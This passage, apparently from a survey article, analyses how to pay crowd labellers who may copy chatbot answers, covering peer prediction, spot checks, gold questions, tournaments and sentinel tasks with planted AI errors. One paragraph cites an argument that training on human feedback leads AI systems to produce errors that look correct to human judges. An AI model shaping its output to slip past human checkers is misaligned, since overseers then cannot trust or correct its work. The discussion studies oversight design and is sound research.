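This would still be a strong deterrent. At the running example's 3 cents a label, a rater who copied all 180 of her labels would save $5.40. Copying would raise her risk of dismissal from about 7% to 50%, so it wouldn't be worthwhile if being dismissed meant losing more than about $13 in future work. The requester could pay a bonus in proportion to the score instead of dismissing people, but honest raters with unusual opinions would still earn less.

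### Why real copiers may be harder to find

The simulated copiers were easy to detect, partly because they copied every label. A real worker may answer some of the questions herself. If she copies half, her expected score among honest partners is halfway between an honest worker's and a full copier's. Assuming the same bell curves as before, an AUC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.70.

The copiers' labels also came from the same prompts as the requester's sample. A real worker would write her own prompt or send a screenshot, perhaps to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. The chatbot's answers might then differ from the requester's sample in the same ways as other copiers' answers.

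The experiments did not pay anyone according to the score, so they measure detection and not incentives. Workers who knew the scoring rule might work harder, switch to a less common language model, or give up because chance affects their pay so much. Only an experiment that pays workers by score could show how they would respond.

The experiments also did not cover a crowd in which most people copy. At most 20% of workers copied a model, far below the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk. The conditioned score compares each worker with her peers, so it should work less well as more of those peers copy. If enough workers copied GPT-4 on comparisons, the score would rank copiers above honest raters, because two copiers agree more than two honest raters do.

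The original raters may include an unknown number of real copiers, whose effect is less predictable. Any rater who copied in 2024 counts as honest in the results, which would make the score look less accurate than it is. But if many raters copied GPT-4, that would also help explain why GPT-4 matched the "human" ratings so well.

### Stronger models

The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests with newer ones. In the most closely related work, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test of whether a language model added to a group of human annotators is indistinguishable from them. A requester who relied on agreement alone would have trouble catching anyone who copied from a model that passed.

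Newer models can match human labels closely. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), two people labelled 200 turns of conversation, and the researchers tested language models against the labels on which both people agreed. In one category, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with those labels far more than the two people had agreed with each other. The comparison favours the model because it wasn't tested on the turns where the two people disagreed.

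A more accurate model makes the conditioned score less useful even when the requester has exactly the right one. In the running example, if her sample is right with probability a, two honest workers score

2 · 0.6² · a(1 − a)

on average, where 0.6 is a careful worker's 80% accuracy minus her 20% error rate. At 74% this gives the familiar 0.139. At 95% it gives 0.034, so the requester would need a much larger bonus to reward the same work. If the sample were always right, the correct label would be the same for every question in a group, and honest workers would score zero. Any agreement that remained would come from mistakes they had in common, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could then reward those mistakes.

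## Checking some answers against trusted ones

All the rules so far compare a worker's labels with her peers' labels, so they can fail when enough peers copy the model. A requester who has a trusted answer, from an expert or her own staff, can compare the worker's label with that instead. Trusted answers are expensive, so she wants to check as few labels as possible.

### The smallest checking rate

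In a spot check, the requester picks some labels at random, obtains a trusted answer T for each, and pays a reward y(R, T) that depends on how the worker's report R compares with it. She pays a flat amount W for every label she doesn't check. The worker knows the checking rate p but not which labels the requester will check. Her expected earnings per label are

- p · E[y(X, T)] + (1 − p) · W − c if she works honestly
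- p · E[y(F, T)] + (1 − p) · W if she submits F, the best report she can make without effort.

The flat amount is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Honest work is the better choice if

p ≥ c / (E[y(X, T)] − E[y(F, T)])

The smallest checking rate that makes effort worthwhile is the cost of effort divided by the amount effort adds to the expected reward. Gao and colleagues derive this condition for students who grade one another's work.

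In the running example, suppose the trusted answers are always right and the requester pays a dollar for each checked label that matches one. Effort costs 3 cents, and a careful worker is right 80% of the time.

| Best free answer | How often it is right | Gain from effort | Smallest checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess | 50% | 0.30 | 10% |
| A copied label | 74% | 0.06 | 50% |

The language model has made honesty five times as expensive to check.

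In return, the requester gets a guarantee that no peer-based rule gave her. The inequality doesn't depend on what other workers do, so honest work is each worker's best choice regardless (a dominant strategy), and universal copying is no longer an equilibrium. Workers also gain nothing by blending copied labels with their own careful judgements, because when the two disagree, the careful judgement is more likely to be right.

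If the trusted answers contain errors, the gain shrinks. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, it falls from 0.06 to 0.048, which raises the smallest rate to 62.5%.

The requester can check fewer labels if she pays more per check, since only the checking rate times the payment matters. She could check 5% of labels for $10 each, or 1% for $50 each. Either way, an honest worker earns an average of 40 cents a label from the checks, for effort that costs him 3 cents. Conditioned scoring required only about 3.3 cents a label, but every worker copying the model was still an equilibrium.

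### What to pay for the unchecked labels

Gao and colleagues prove that a requester usually has to check more labels if she pays for the unchecked ones by peer prediction than if she pays a flat amount for them, even though the flat payment looks wasteful.

Suppose she pays 20 cents per unit of correlated agreement on the labels she doesn't check, and everyone is copying. A worker who starts to think for herself gains 6 cents on each checked label. On each unchecked one she loses 20 × (0.461 − 0.144) = 6.3 cents, because her labels no longer match those of the copiers. She also bears the cost of effort. She will switch only if

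6p ≥ 3 + 6.3(1 − p)

which requires the requester to check 76% of labels. With flat pay, 50% was enough.

The requester could accept a weaker guarantee, in which universal copying is still an equilibrium but workers earn more when they are all honest. This still requires a checking rate of 74%, because copiers also earn more than honest workers on the unchecked labels.

The general theorem covers both routes. Suppose that careful work took no effort and the requester checked nothing. If copying together would then be an equilibrium that paid every worker at least as well as honesty, adding peer prediction can never reduce the number of checks needed. Gao and colleagues show that the payment rules from a dozen earlier papers meet this condition if all the workers see the same low-effort signal and its values are equally common. They also report that the flat-pay version worked well over three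 years of peer grading in a large class.

Their result concerns the number of checks, not the wages. They had in mind grades and points, which a teacher can award for free, but a requester who pays money must count both the checks and the wages.

De Alfaro and colleagues, whose scheme Gao and colleagues describe, get more use from a small number of checks by arranging students in a tree. They check only the top layer against trusted graders and pay each lower layer for agreeing with the one above. In the running example, the bonus of about 83 cents that kept a worker honest under correlated agreement would also be enough here, but only if she knows which layer she is in and trusts that the layers above are doing the work.

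### If the requester samples the model herself

The theorem's condition can fail when the requester has her own model sample. Under conditioned correlated agreement, two honest workers score 0.139 and two copiers 0.036, so copying together no longer pays better. These are the checking rates for the running example, again with 20 cents per unit of score on unchecked labels:

| Pay for unchecked labels | Rate that ends universal copying | Rate at which all-honest pays better than all-copying |
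|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% | 50% |
| Correlated agreement | 76% | 74% |
| Conditioned correlated agreement | 54% | 24% |

To remove copying as an equilibrium, the requester still needs at least as many checks as with flat pay, because a labeller who stops copying while the others continue will agree with them less often. If she only wants the honest equilibrium to pay labellers more than the copying one, conditioning halves the number of checks she needs.

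This saving depends on her sampling the same model the copiers use. If they use a different one whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with those of her model, they score 0.170 together, the theorem's condition holds again, and she needs to check 55%.

She can also use her sample in the check. Suppose she pays 50 cents for a correct label that agrees with the language model and $1.50 for a correct label that differs from it. An honest worker then earns an average of 60.8 cents per checked label and a copier earns 39.0, so effort adds 21.8 cents instead of 6. The smallest checking rate falls to 14%, and the average payment from checks falls from 40 cents a label to about 8. Pay for everything else is still flat, and no worker's pay depends on other workers.

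If the copiers use the model whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 with those of her own sample, the rate rises only to 17%. If the errors are unrelated, the rate is 66%, which is worse than if she paid a dollar for every correct label. The premium also has to be moderate, because at $5 for a correct label that differs, workers could earn more by submitting the opposite of the model's answer than by thinking.

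### Gold questions

A spot check needs a new trusted answer each time. A gold question is one whose answer the requester already knows, and she can give it to thousands of workers, unmarked among their other questions. Reusing the question makes each check nearly free, but workers may learn to recognise it.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how to choose such questions for comparisons of chatbot answers. They represent a worker's effort by a number θ between 0 and 1. In one version of their model, θ is the share of questions she answers carefully, and she flips a coin on the rest. In the other, it weakens her preferences in the Bradley–Terry formula:

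Pr(worker prefers answer 1) = σ(θ · (r₁ − r₂))

The parameter θ measures how carefully a labeller chooses, from 0 if she flips a coin to 1 if she chooses as a careful person would. The requester estimates θ from her answers to the gold questions, which already have trusted answers, and pays her a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

The model leads to two criteria for gold questions. The answer should be certain, because a question that splits careful workers evenly can't distinguish them from workers who answer at random. The question should also look like all the others, or workers will make an effort only on the gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using from a few tens to about a hundred gold questions, because workers can identify a small set more easily.

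To find certain questions cheaply, they use a reward model. They calculate how likely it thinks people are to prefer each answer, and choose the questions where this probability is furthest from one half. On most of six datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of questions where it was most confident. (One of the six, UltraFeedback, has ratings from GPT-4 rather than people.)

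They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers on nine questions, two of them gold. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base payment for getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like all the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction such as "Please select Response 1".

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, passed both gold | Accuracy on the other seven, failed at least one |
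|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good workers from bad slightly better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7. With 45 people in each group and seven questions per person, that difference could easily be chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the ordinary-looking questions influence behaviour more strongly, but everybody was offered a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether gold questions made anyone work harder.

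A bigger problem is the assumption that a lazy worker flips a coin. A lazy worker with a chatbot would do much better, because the selection method favours questions that a language model is likely to get right. On all nine questions in the experiment, a reward model scored the answer that counted as correct far higher than the alternative. A worker who submitted that model's choices would have passed both gold questions and scored 100% on the other seven, compared with 92.2% for the careful people.

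People who copy use chatbots rather than reward models, but a chatbot can easily choose the safer of two answers. If it passes the gold questions as often as a careful worker, careful work earns no more than copying, however often the requester checks. If it passes more often, the bonus rewards copying. Gold questions chosen because their answers are certain will still catch guessers, so they may push guessers towards copying. To catch copiers, the requester needs questions that the language model gets wrong.

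### A threshold or a sliding scale

So far we have assumed that workers care only about their average earnings. Most people also dislike risk, and basing their pay on a few checks makes it depend partly on luck, so the requester has to pay them extra. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how fast this extra cost shrinks as the number of checked labels, n, grows.

They compare two contracts. A threshold contract pays a bonus if at least k of the n labels pass. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share that pass. The benchmark is what the requester would earn if she could observe effort directly, and the loss is how far she falls short of it:

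- threshold bonus: loss proportional to 1 / √(I · n · log n)
- linear bonus: loss proportional to 1 / (I · n)

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much we learn about effort from one check. It is the square of the rate at which the chance of passing rises with effort, divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. No contract can make the loss shrink faster than the linear contract does.

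Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to a quarter under a linear bonus, but only to about 44% under a threshold bonus. The threshold does worse because if more checks made a careful worker almost certain to pass, she could relax a little and still probably pass. She cuts her effort until her margin above the threshold is only about √(log n / n), where n is the number of checks. That leaves a real risk of missing the bonus, which the requester has to pay her to bear.

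An earlier result by Frick and colleagues favoured thresholds, with a loss that shrinks exponentially. They assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, so no worker could reduce effort only slightly. A labeller can decide how much effort to put into each question, so the slower rates suit labelling better.

If workers don't mind risk and the requester can fine them, a single check is enough to eliminate the loss. The requester sets the slope of a linear bonus so that extra effort is just worthwhile, then deducts a fixed amount to lower the average wage.

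Liu, Wang and colleagues also assume that a careless worker guesses by flipping a coin. In the running example, replacing a careful label with a guess lowers the chance of passing by 0.30, while replacing it with a copied label lowers it by only 0.06. Fisher information depends on the square of this difference, so it falls by a factor of 25. The requester would need 25 times as many checks to reduce a linear contract's loss to the same level.

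### Prizes for workers who can't be fined

Platforms rarely let a requester take money from a worker who does badly. Economists call this limited liability. It makes spot checks so expensive in the running example because copiers collect most of the reward, and the requester can't take it back with a fixed deduction.

Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, propose rank-order prizes instead. The requester scores the workers, ranks them, and pays a preset amount for each place. In their simulations based on real data, such tournaments greatly reduced the cost of inducing effort.

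In the running example, suppose two workers each label 100 different questions, and the one with more correct labels wins the only prize. Two honest workers each win half the time. A worker who copies all 100 labels expects six fewer correct answers than an honest rival, and wins about 16% of the time. Effort therefore raises her chance of winning by about 34 percentage points and costs her $3, so a prize of $8.72 makes the effort worthwhile.

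| Share of labels checked | Prize needed | Average pay per label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.72 | 4.4 cents |
| 50% | $11.42 | 5.7 cents |
| 10% | about $24 | 12 cents |

A fixed reward per correct label costs 40 cents a label at any of these rates. The tournament is cheaper because it pays labellers for doing better than a rival, and a copier gets nothing for the 74 answers she would have got right anyway.

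Because the scores come from trusted answers, a reviewer gains the same from effort whether her rival works or copies. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) gives the general condition for a contest between two reviewers of the same item. Whatever her rival does, a reviewer does at least as well by working if the prize, multiplied by the smallest amount that working could raise her chance of winning, is at least the cost of her effort.

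Tournaments increase the risk to the worker, though. Half of the honest workers in this example would earn nothing for 100 labels, and many people would refuse to work on those terms. Larger groups with several prizes would reduce this risk.

A tournament can also undermine an otherwise sound scoring rule. Under the rules in the earlier sections, honesty gives a worker the highest average score, but a worker trying to beat a rival may accept a lower average for a better chance of an exceptional score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that such rules keep workers truthful only if pay rises linearly with the score. It studies an alternative, a score where honesty gives the worker a better chance of clearing any given threshold. A simple count of correct labels has this property when the trusted answers are right, since a worker with 80% accuracy is more likely to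 clear any threshold than one with 74%.

### Learning the price from the labels

All these calculations assume a known cost of effort, but a real requester doesn't know how much her workers would want to be paid for an hour of careful reading. She could offer a bonus, see how well people work, and then adjust the bonus. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) gives a method for doing this without any trusted answers.

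In their model, each worker finds some questions more tiresome than others and makes an effort only when the cost is low enough for the bonus on offer. The requester tries various bonus levels and estimates accuracy from how often workers match. If each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they match with probability

m = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = ½ + ½√(2m − 1)

She then chooses the bonus that best balances accuracy and cost. Workers might slack off on purpose to make her think good work needs a higher bonus. To prevent this, Liu and Chen split the workers into two groups and use each group's labels to set the other group's bonus.

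They prove that over T rounds, the total shortfall from not knowing the best bonus grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The limit on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly, like 1/T^(1/4), and cutting it by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

The accuracy formula gives too high a figure when workers copy a language model. Careful workers match each other on 68% of questions, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 80%. Copiers match on 96.1%, and the formula gives 98%, although they are right only 74% of the time. A requester who used this method would see nearly perfect accuracy at any bonus that led all the workers to copy, and would settle on a low one. Spot-checking 100 labels at each bonus level would reveal the mistake, because about 74 would be right instead of 98 wherever everyone copied.

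### Spot checks as a yardstick

Trusted answers can also be used to compare very different payment rules. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rate each rule by the share of labels a requester would have to spot-check to motivate workers equally well. A rule with an equivalence of 0.2 motivates workers as well as checking 20% of labels. An equivalence of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking every label.

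A requester can calculate how large a prize to offer from the scoring rule's sensitivity, a measure that Zhang and Schoenebeck introduced. Sensitivity is the rate at which a worker's average score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of her score. A tournament with a more sensitive score needs smaller prizes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two workers compete for one prize and their scores follow bell curves. Doubling the sensitivity halves the prize needed to sustain a given level of effort, until the prize only just compensates the workers for that effort.

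Zhang and Schoenebeck found that when workers already make a fair effort, peer prediction is about as sensitive as spot-checking 20% of labels. In the running example, when a worker and her partners are honest, correlated agreement is equivalent to checking about 26% of labels, whether she is tempted to guess or to copy.

Xu and colleagues argue that this result refutes, or at least qualifies, Gao and colleagues' finding that peer prediction makes things worse, but the two results address different questions. Xu and colleagues ask what one worker gains from a little more effort when everyone else is already working. They assume that workers report whatever they observe, and that their observations depend only on the truth and their own effort. Their model therefore leaves out the possibility that Gao and colleagues' proof depends on, which is that workers switch to a signal others share.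 A high equivalence doesn't mean that a requester is protected from workers who all copy the same source.

The yardstick also depends on what the worker would do instead of working. In the running example, conditioned correlated agreement is equivalent to checking only about 16% of labels if the worker would otherwise guess. If the worker would otherwise copy, it is more sensitive than checking every label, so it exceeds the top of the scale. This is because a plain spot check only counts correct answers, and copiers get many answers right. Measured against the spot check that pays 50 cents or $1.50, the conditioned score is equivalent to checking about 40% of labels.

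### When the label is a preference

The requester can get a trusted answer when a labeller is judging in place of the developer's staff or giving evidence about a fact. But when the requester wants to know which of two answers the labeller prefers, an expert's label can't be used to check the labeller's, because it only reports the expert's own preference.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much this weakens a check. Let p be the share of careful people who prefer answer 1, and pₑ the probability that the expert does. A worker who is careful on a share η of questions agrees with the expert with probability

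(1 + c̄ · η) / 2, where c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

If 90% of people prefer answer 1, and the expert has a 90% chance of preferring it too, a careful worker agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If the split is 60 to 40, she agrees only 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% she would get by flipping a coin.

On three of the four preference datasets they examined, the requester would need 100 to 500 checks per worker to tell careful workers from careless ones with reasonable confidence. For someone who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that could mean having experts recheck a few hundred every week. They point out that a company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling.

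Copying makes the problem worse. Suppose a chatbot has learned which answer most people prefer and always picks it. It agrees with the expert 60% of the time on the questions with a 60–40 split and 90% of the time on the 90–10 questions, compared with 52% and 82% for an honest worker. The honest worker agrees less often because she sometimes holds the minority view. No checking rate can fix this, because effort lowers the expected reward.

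Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the requester check a worker against herself, by giving her some questions twice and seeing whether she chooses the same answer both times. This needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. In their simulations, where careful workers repeat their choice 99% of the time, this method usually works better than checking against an expert.

However, chatbots are consistent too. In the running example, two copied labels for the same question match 96.1% of the time. A requester using their formula with the same 99% would conclude that the copier had worked carefully on 94% of the questions, and someone who always picks the longer answer would pass every time.

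Repeating a question would be a better test if the requester knew that the worker's first answer was her own. The requester could collect some labels in a supervised session, without phones or other browser windows, and repeat the questions in the paid work weeks later. An honest worker with stable tastes would mostly give the same answers, while a copier's answers would change wherever the chatbot disagreed with her original ones.

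## Why pay for accuracy fails as models improve, and planted errors as a remedy

Checking labels against trusted answers becomes more expensive as language models improve, because copied labels pass more often. The problem is worst when the requester shows the worker the AI's answer and asks them to correct it if it is wrong, which labelling platforms such as Labelbox and Label Studio support. The worker can accept the answer with one click, and if the AI is nearly always right, the results look much the same whether or not anyone checked them.

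The more reliable an AI is, the more a firm has to pay people to keep watching for its mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human–AI contracting paradox in 2025. Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists what a rational firm might do instead. The firm could hold back from using the better AI, use the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI to keep people alert.

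People seem to make less effort when the AI is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they saw. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts online made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

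### Why the bill grows

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, work out how fast the cost of accuracy pay rises. Their model has these parts:

- p is the probability that the AI's answer is wrong.
- e is the worker's effort, from 0 to 1, and c(e) is what that effort costs her.
- q(e) is the probability that she notices and corrects a wrong answer.

They assume that she never spoils a correct answer, so her final answer is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If she earns R for each correct answer, her average gain is

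R · [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

A little more effort raises her pay only if the AI was wrong, so the benefit of effort is proportional to p. She stops where the extra pay equals the extra cost:

R · p · q′(e) = c′(e)

Suppose that q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in dollars. The condition becomes e = Rp, so an effort of 0.8 requires a reward of 0.8/p:

| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay with effort 0.8 | Average pay with no effort |
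|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $3.84 | $3.20 |
| 5% | $16 | $15.84 | $15.20 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | $79.20 |

In every row, checking raises the worker's pay by 64 cents and takes effort she values at 32 cents. The rest of her pay is for answers that the AI got right.

Yin and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and workers don't mind risk, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. The theorem assumes that the requester can't fine workers. If she could, a fixed deduction of $79.20 in the last row would reduce average pay to 64 cents.

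Their second theorem covers every rule under which pay depends only on which answers are correct and never falls when one more is correct. It includes spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and, in their view, rewards for agreeing with other workers. For workers who don't mind risk,

average pay ≥ K · log(1/p)

where K depends on the effort required. Workers who dislike risk need more. To see where the logarithm comes from, let w(x) be average pay when a share x of answers is right. As the AI improves, effort changes x by less and less, so w has to climb ever more steeply as x approaches 1, at a rate of at least K/(1 − x). Adding up those rates gives a logarithm.

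The payment therefore still grows without limit, but its guaranteed growth is much slower. When the error rate p falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p rises twentyfold, while log(1/p) rises slightly less than threefold.

The proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A requester who knows the error rate, p, can design a rule for it and pay much less. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time and she pays one bonus of about $97.50 if all 100 of a worker's answers are right. The worker again chooses an effort of 0.8, but average pay per task falls from $79.84 to about 80 cents.

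However, the requester has to know the right answer to all 100 questions. Tying the bonus to m checked answers can cut the average payment by a factor of m at most, so to hold pay steady as the AI's error rate p falls, she has to check more answers in proportion to 1/p. If the AI is wrong once in 10,000 answers, keeping pay at 80 cents a task would take 10,000 trusted answers per worker. With far fewer, the AI would probably get every checked question right, leaving the worker no mistake to catch.

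### Planting the mistakes

Yin and colleagues propose putting mistakes where the requester can check them. On a random share ρ of tasks, she shows the worker an AI answer that she knows is wrong. These are sentinel tasks, and the worker earns a bonus b for each one that she gets right. Her average gain from the bonus, after the cost of effort, is

ρ · b · q(e) − c(e)

and she chooses her effort so that

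ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e)

With the same q and c as before, e = ρb, so effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If one task in ten is a sentinel and the bonus is $8, effort is 0.8 and the average bonus is 0.1 × $8 × 0.8 = 64 cents a task, however good the AI becomes.

Sentinels stop the price of effort from rising as the AI improves, but labellers still catch fewer real mistakes for the same effort. The requester already knows the answer to one task in ten, so each new answer costs her about 71 cents in bonuses. Catching a real mistake therefore costs her $4.44 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time and $89 if it is wrong 1% of the time. If missing a mistake would cost her less than catching it, she does better to use the AI alone.

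In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives a similar threshold for someone who spends her own time on checking, repairs and the consequences of missed errors. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses her ten hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this threshold, she would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

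Another way around the second theorem is to pay only when a worker corrects a real AI mistake. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as whether the worker was right. If the AI's error rate is 1%, a reward of $80 per correction produces an effort of 0.8, again at an average cost of 64 cents a task.

But pay would then depend largely on luck. Over 100 tasks, a worker would average $64 under either scheme, but her total would typically vary by about $71 with rewards for real corrections and by $22 with sentinels. More than a third of workers would get 100 tasks with no AI mistakes. The requester would also have to verify every claimed correction and know p before setting the reward.

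### Workers who disagree with everything

In Yin and colleagues' model, a worker who makes no effort accepts the AI's answer. If there are only two labels, she can instead reverse every answer without reading anything. The label shown on a sentinel task is wrong, so reversing it gives the right answer and she collects every bonus. With the numbers above, she earns 80 cents a task, while a worker who checks honestly keeps 32 cents after the cost of effort.

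The requester can prevent this by adding control tasks, on which she knows that the AI's answer is right, and paying a bonus to workers who leave it alone. Suppose that sentinels and controls each make up a tenth of the tasks and both pay $8. A worker's average gain per task after the cost of effort is then:

| Strategy | Sentinels only | Sentinels and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Check with effort 0.8 | $0.32 | $1.12 |
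| Always accept the AI's answer | $0 | $0.80 |
| Always reverse it | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Checking is now the best strategy, but the average bonus has risen from 64 cents to $1.44.

Careful people also reject correct answers by mistake. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts reviewed AI judgements that included planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct judgements. If workers reviewing an AI that was right 99% of the time caught errors and rejected correct answers at the same rates, and every disagreement changed a label, accuracy would fall to just under 90%.

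A sentinel scheme is also less effective if workers catch only 44% of mistakes at full effort. The requester would have to raise the bonus from $8 to about $18 to get an effort of 0.8. She would still pay 64 cents on average, but workers would catch 35% of the AI's mistakes instead of 80%.

### Making mistakes that look natural

If workers can recognise sentinels, they will check those and accept everything else. Partial recognition does less damage. Suppose 10% of tasks are sentinels, but a worker thinks a particular ordinary task has only an 8% chance of being one. With a bonus of $8, her effort on that task falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

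Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels. The requester can alter a correct AI answer, for instance by moving a box drawn around an object in a picture. This is easy to do in bulk, but workers may learn to spot the alterations. Or she can reuse real AI mistakes that people later corrected. These look exactly like other AI mistakes, but she can use only as many as she has collected.

They argue that an artificial mistake can still be useful if it is easy to correct but hard to find. In proofreading, most of the work is reading closely enough to notice errors. A worker who has to read the whole text to find a planted mistake will also have a chance to notice a real one.

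Planting errors only works if the planted mistakes are about as hard to find as real ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that real AI errors may be unusually hard for people to see, because they may not resemble human errors and because training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges. An invented mistake has not gone through that training, so it may be easier to spot. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that planted errors measure how well people detect the kinds of error that were planted, but not kinds that nobody thought of.

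### Simulated workers and real ones

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations on existing data. In one test, they used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate approval of Biden's and Trump's messages after the 2020 US election, and in another, they estimated how strongly two properties of proteins are associated. A program predicted every answer, and simulated workers, paid from a limited budget, checked some of them. To reach the same precision as three standard methods, the sentinel scheme needed about 80% less money for the survey and about 70% less for the proteins.

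All the workers were simulated. They made exactly the effort the formula predicts and could not reverse every answer, although the survey had only two possible labels. In a further test, they made only 25 to 75% of the predicted effort, and the scheme still gave more precise estimates than the standard methods.

The savings may also be overstated because the procedure printed in the paper leaves bonuses out of its budget. The budget covers base pay and the cost of making sentinels, but at the chosen settings bonuses cost as much as base pay. If the simulations also left out bonuses, the true savings could be as low as about 60% and 40%.

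An experiment with real workers tested a related idea. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, recruited 180 people on Prolific to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures within five minutes. Participants saw an AI's answer and its level of confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the picture themselves. Holstein and colleagues compared three ways of paying them:

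- The baseline group earned 6 pence for any correct answer.
- The flat-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to classify the picture themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for classifying a picture themselves, but only if the AI's confidence was low.

On pictures where people usually beat the AI, accuracy was 50% in the baseline group, 48% with the flat bonus and 57% with the targeted one. Across all pictures, accuracy was similar, at 64%, 63% and 65% respectively.

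The flat bonus also encouraged people to pretend to work independently. They chose to classify a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline group and 32% with the targeted bonus. Some of them must have looked at the picture and agreed with the AI, so 45% overestimates cheating. But several participants said they chose to "solve" pictures because of the bonus. Bonuses for independent work are easy to exploit if the requester can't tell who did it.

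The targeted bonus also fits one of Wharton's recommendations, which is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Workers can then save their effort for the tasks where it is likely to matter.

### Sudden switches

In the sentinel formula, effort rises and falls smoothly with the bonus, but real workers can also change how they work altogether. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. They show that a tiny change in circumstances can make her switch abruptly from doing the task herself to handing it over.

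Using numbers from their illustration, suppose that a worker is right 75% of the time, gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She can use a free AI that is right 65% of the time, but she can't spot its mistakes. Handing over the task lowers her chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success leaves her 14 better off than failure, so her average payoff falls by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. If she would give up at most 1.3 to avoid the work, she does it herself. Once the AI improves to 66%, handing over lowers her average payoff by only 1.26, so she stops working and her accuracy drops from 75% to 66%.

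Checking fades out more gradually in their model. Near the border with pure delegation, workers who delegate check less the worse they are at spotting errors, until they don't check at all. Lijo saw a sharper change in an experiment with AI reviewers, which switched between checking and not checking near the point where the costs broke even. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they gave the true rate. People may behave differently from AI reviewers.

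A requester who tests one level of pay may learn little about how workers would behave at a slightly lower one. A small cut could lead many workers to switch from judging to copying at once, particularly if judging takes them similar effort and they use the same chatbot.

### When the worker brings her own chatbot

A requester can plant errors in the output of the tool they provide, but not in the output of a chatbot the worker opens on her phone. The worker can even use the chatbot to find the sentinels. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, submitting its answers earns her about 79 cents a task from the sentinel bonus with no effort, while honest checking leaves her with 32 cents.

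Planting subtler mistakes may not help for long. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by putting 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models caught the first set immediately. Making harder errors required deleting text from the papers, so that a reviewer had to notice what was missing.

For comparison labels, the requester supplies no AI answer to falsify, so she needs gold questions that chatbots get wrong. In the running example, ordinary spot checks at a dollar per correct answer have to cover at least half of all labels. Suppose she instead uses gold questions, half of which the copiers' language model gets wrong. Copiers, guessers and workers who always reverse the chatbot's answer would then all pass half of them. Careful workers would still pass 80% if their errors are independent of the model's, and the checks would have to cover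 only at least 10% of labels.

The saving is smaller if the questions that fool the language model are also hard for people. If careful workers are right on 50% of those questions and 90% of the others, they pass 70% of the gold questions, and the requester has to check 15% of labels. The saving also depends on which chatbot the workers use. If its errors have a correlation of 0.77 with those of the requester's model, a copier passes about 56% of the gold questions, and the requester has to check about 12% of labels. If the errors are unrelated, the share to check goes back to 50%.

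The main obstacle is finding enough questions that the language model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on a quarter of questions, the requester needs trusted answers to about 200 questions to find 50 that it fails. If it is wrong on 1%, she needs about 5,000. She also has to keep replacing the questions she finds, because next year's model may answer them correctly.

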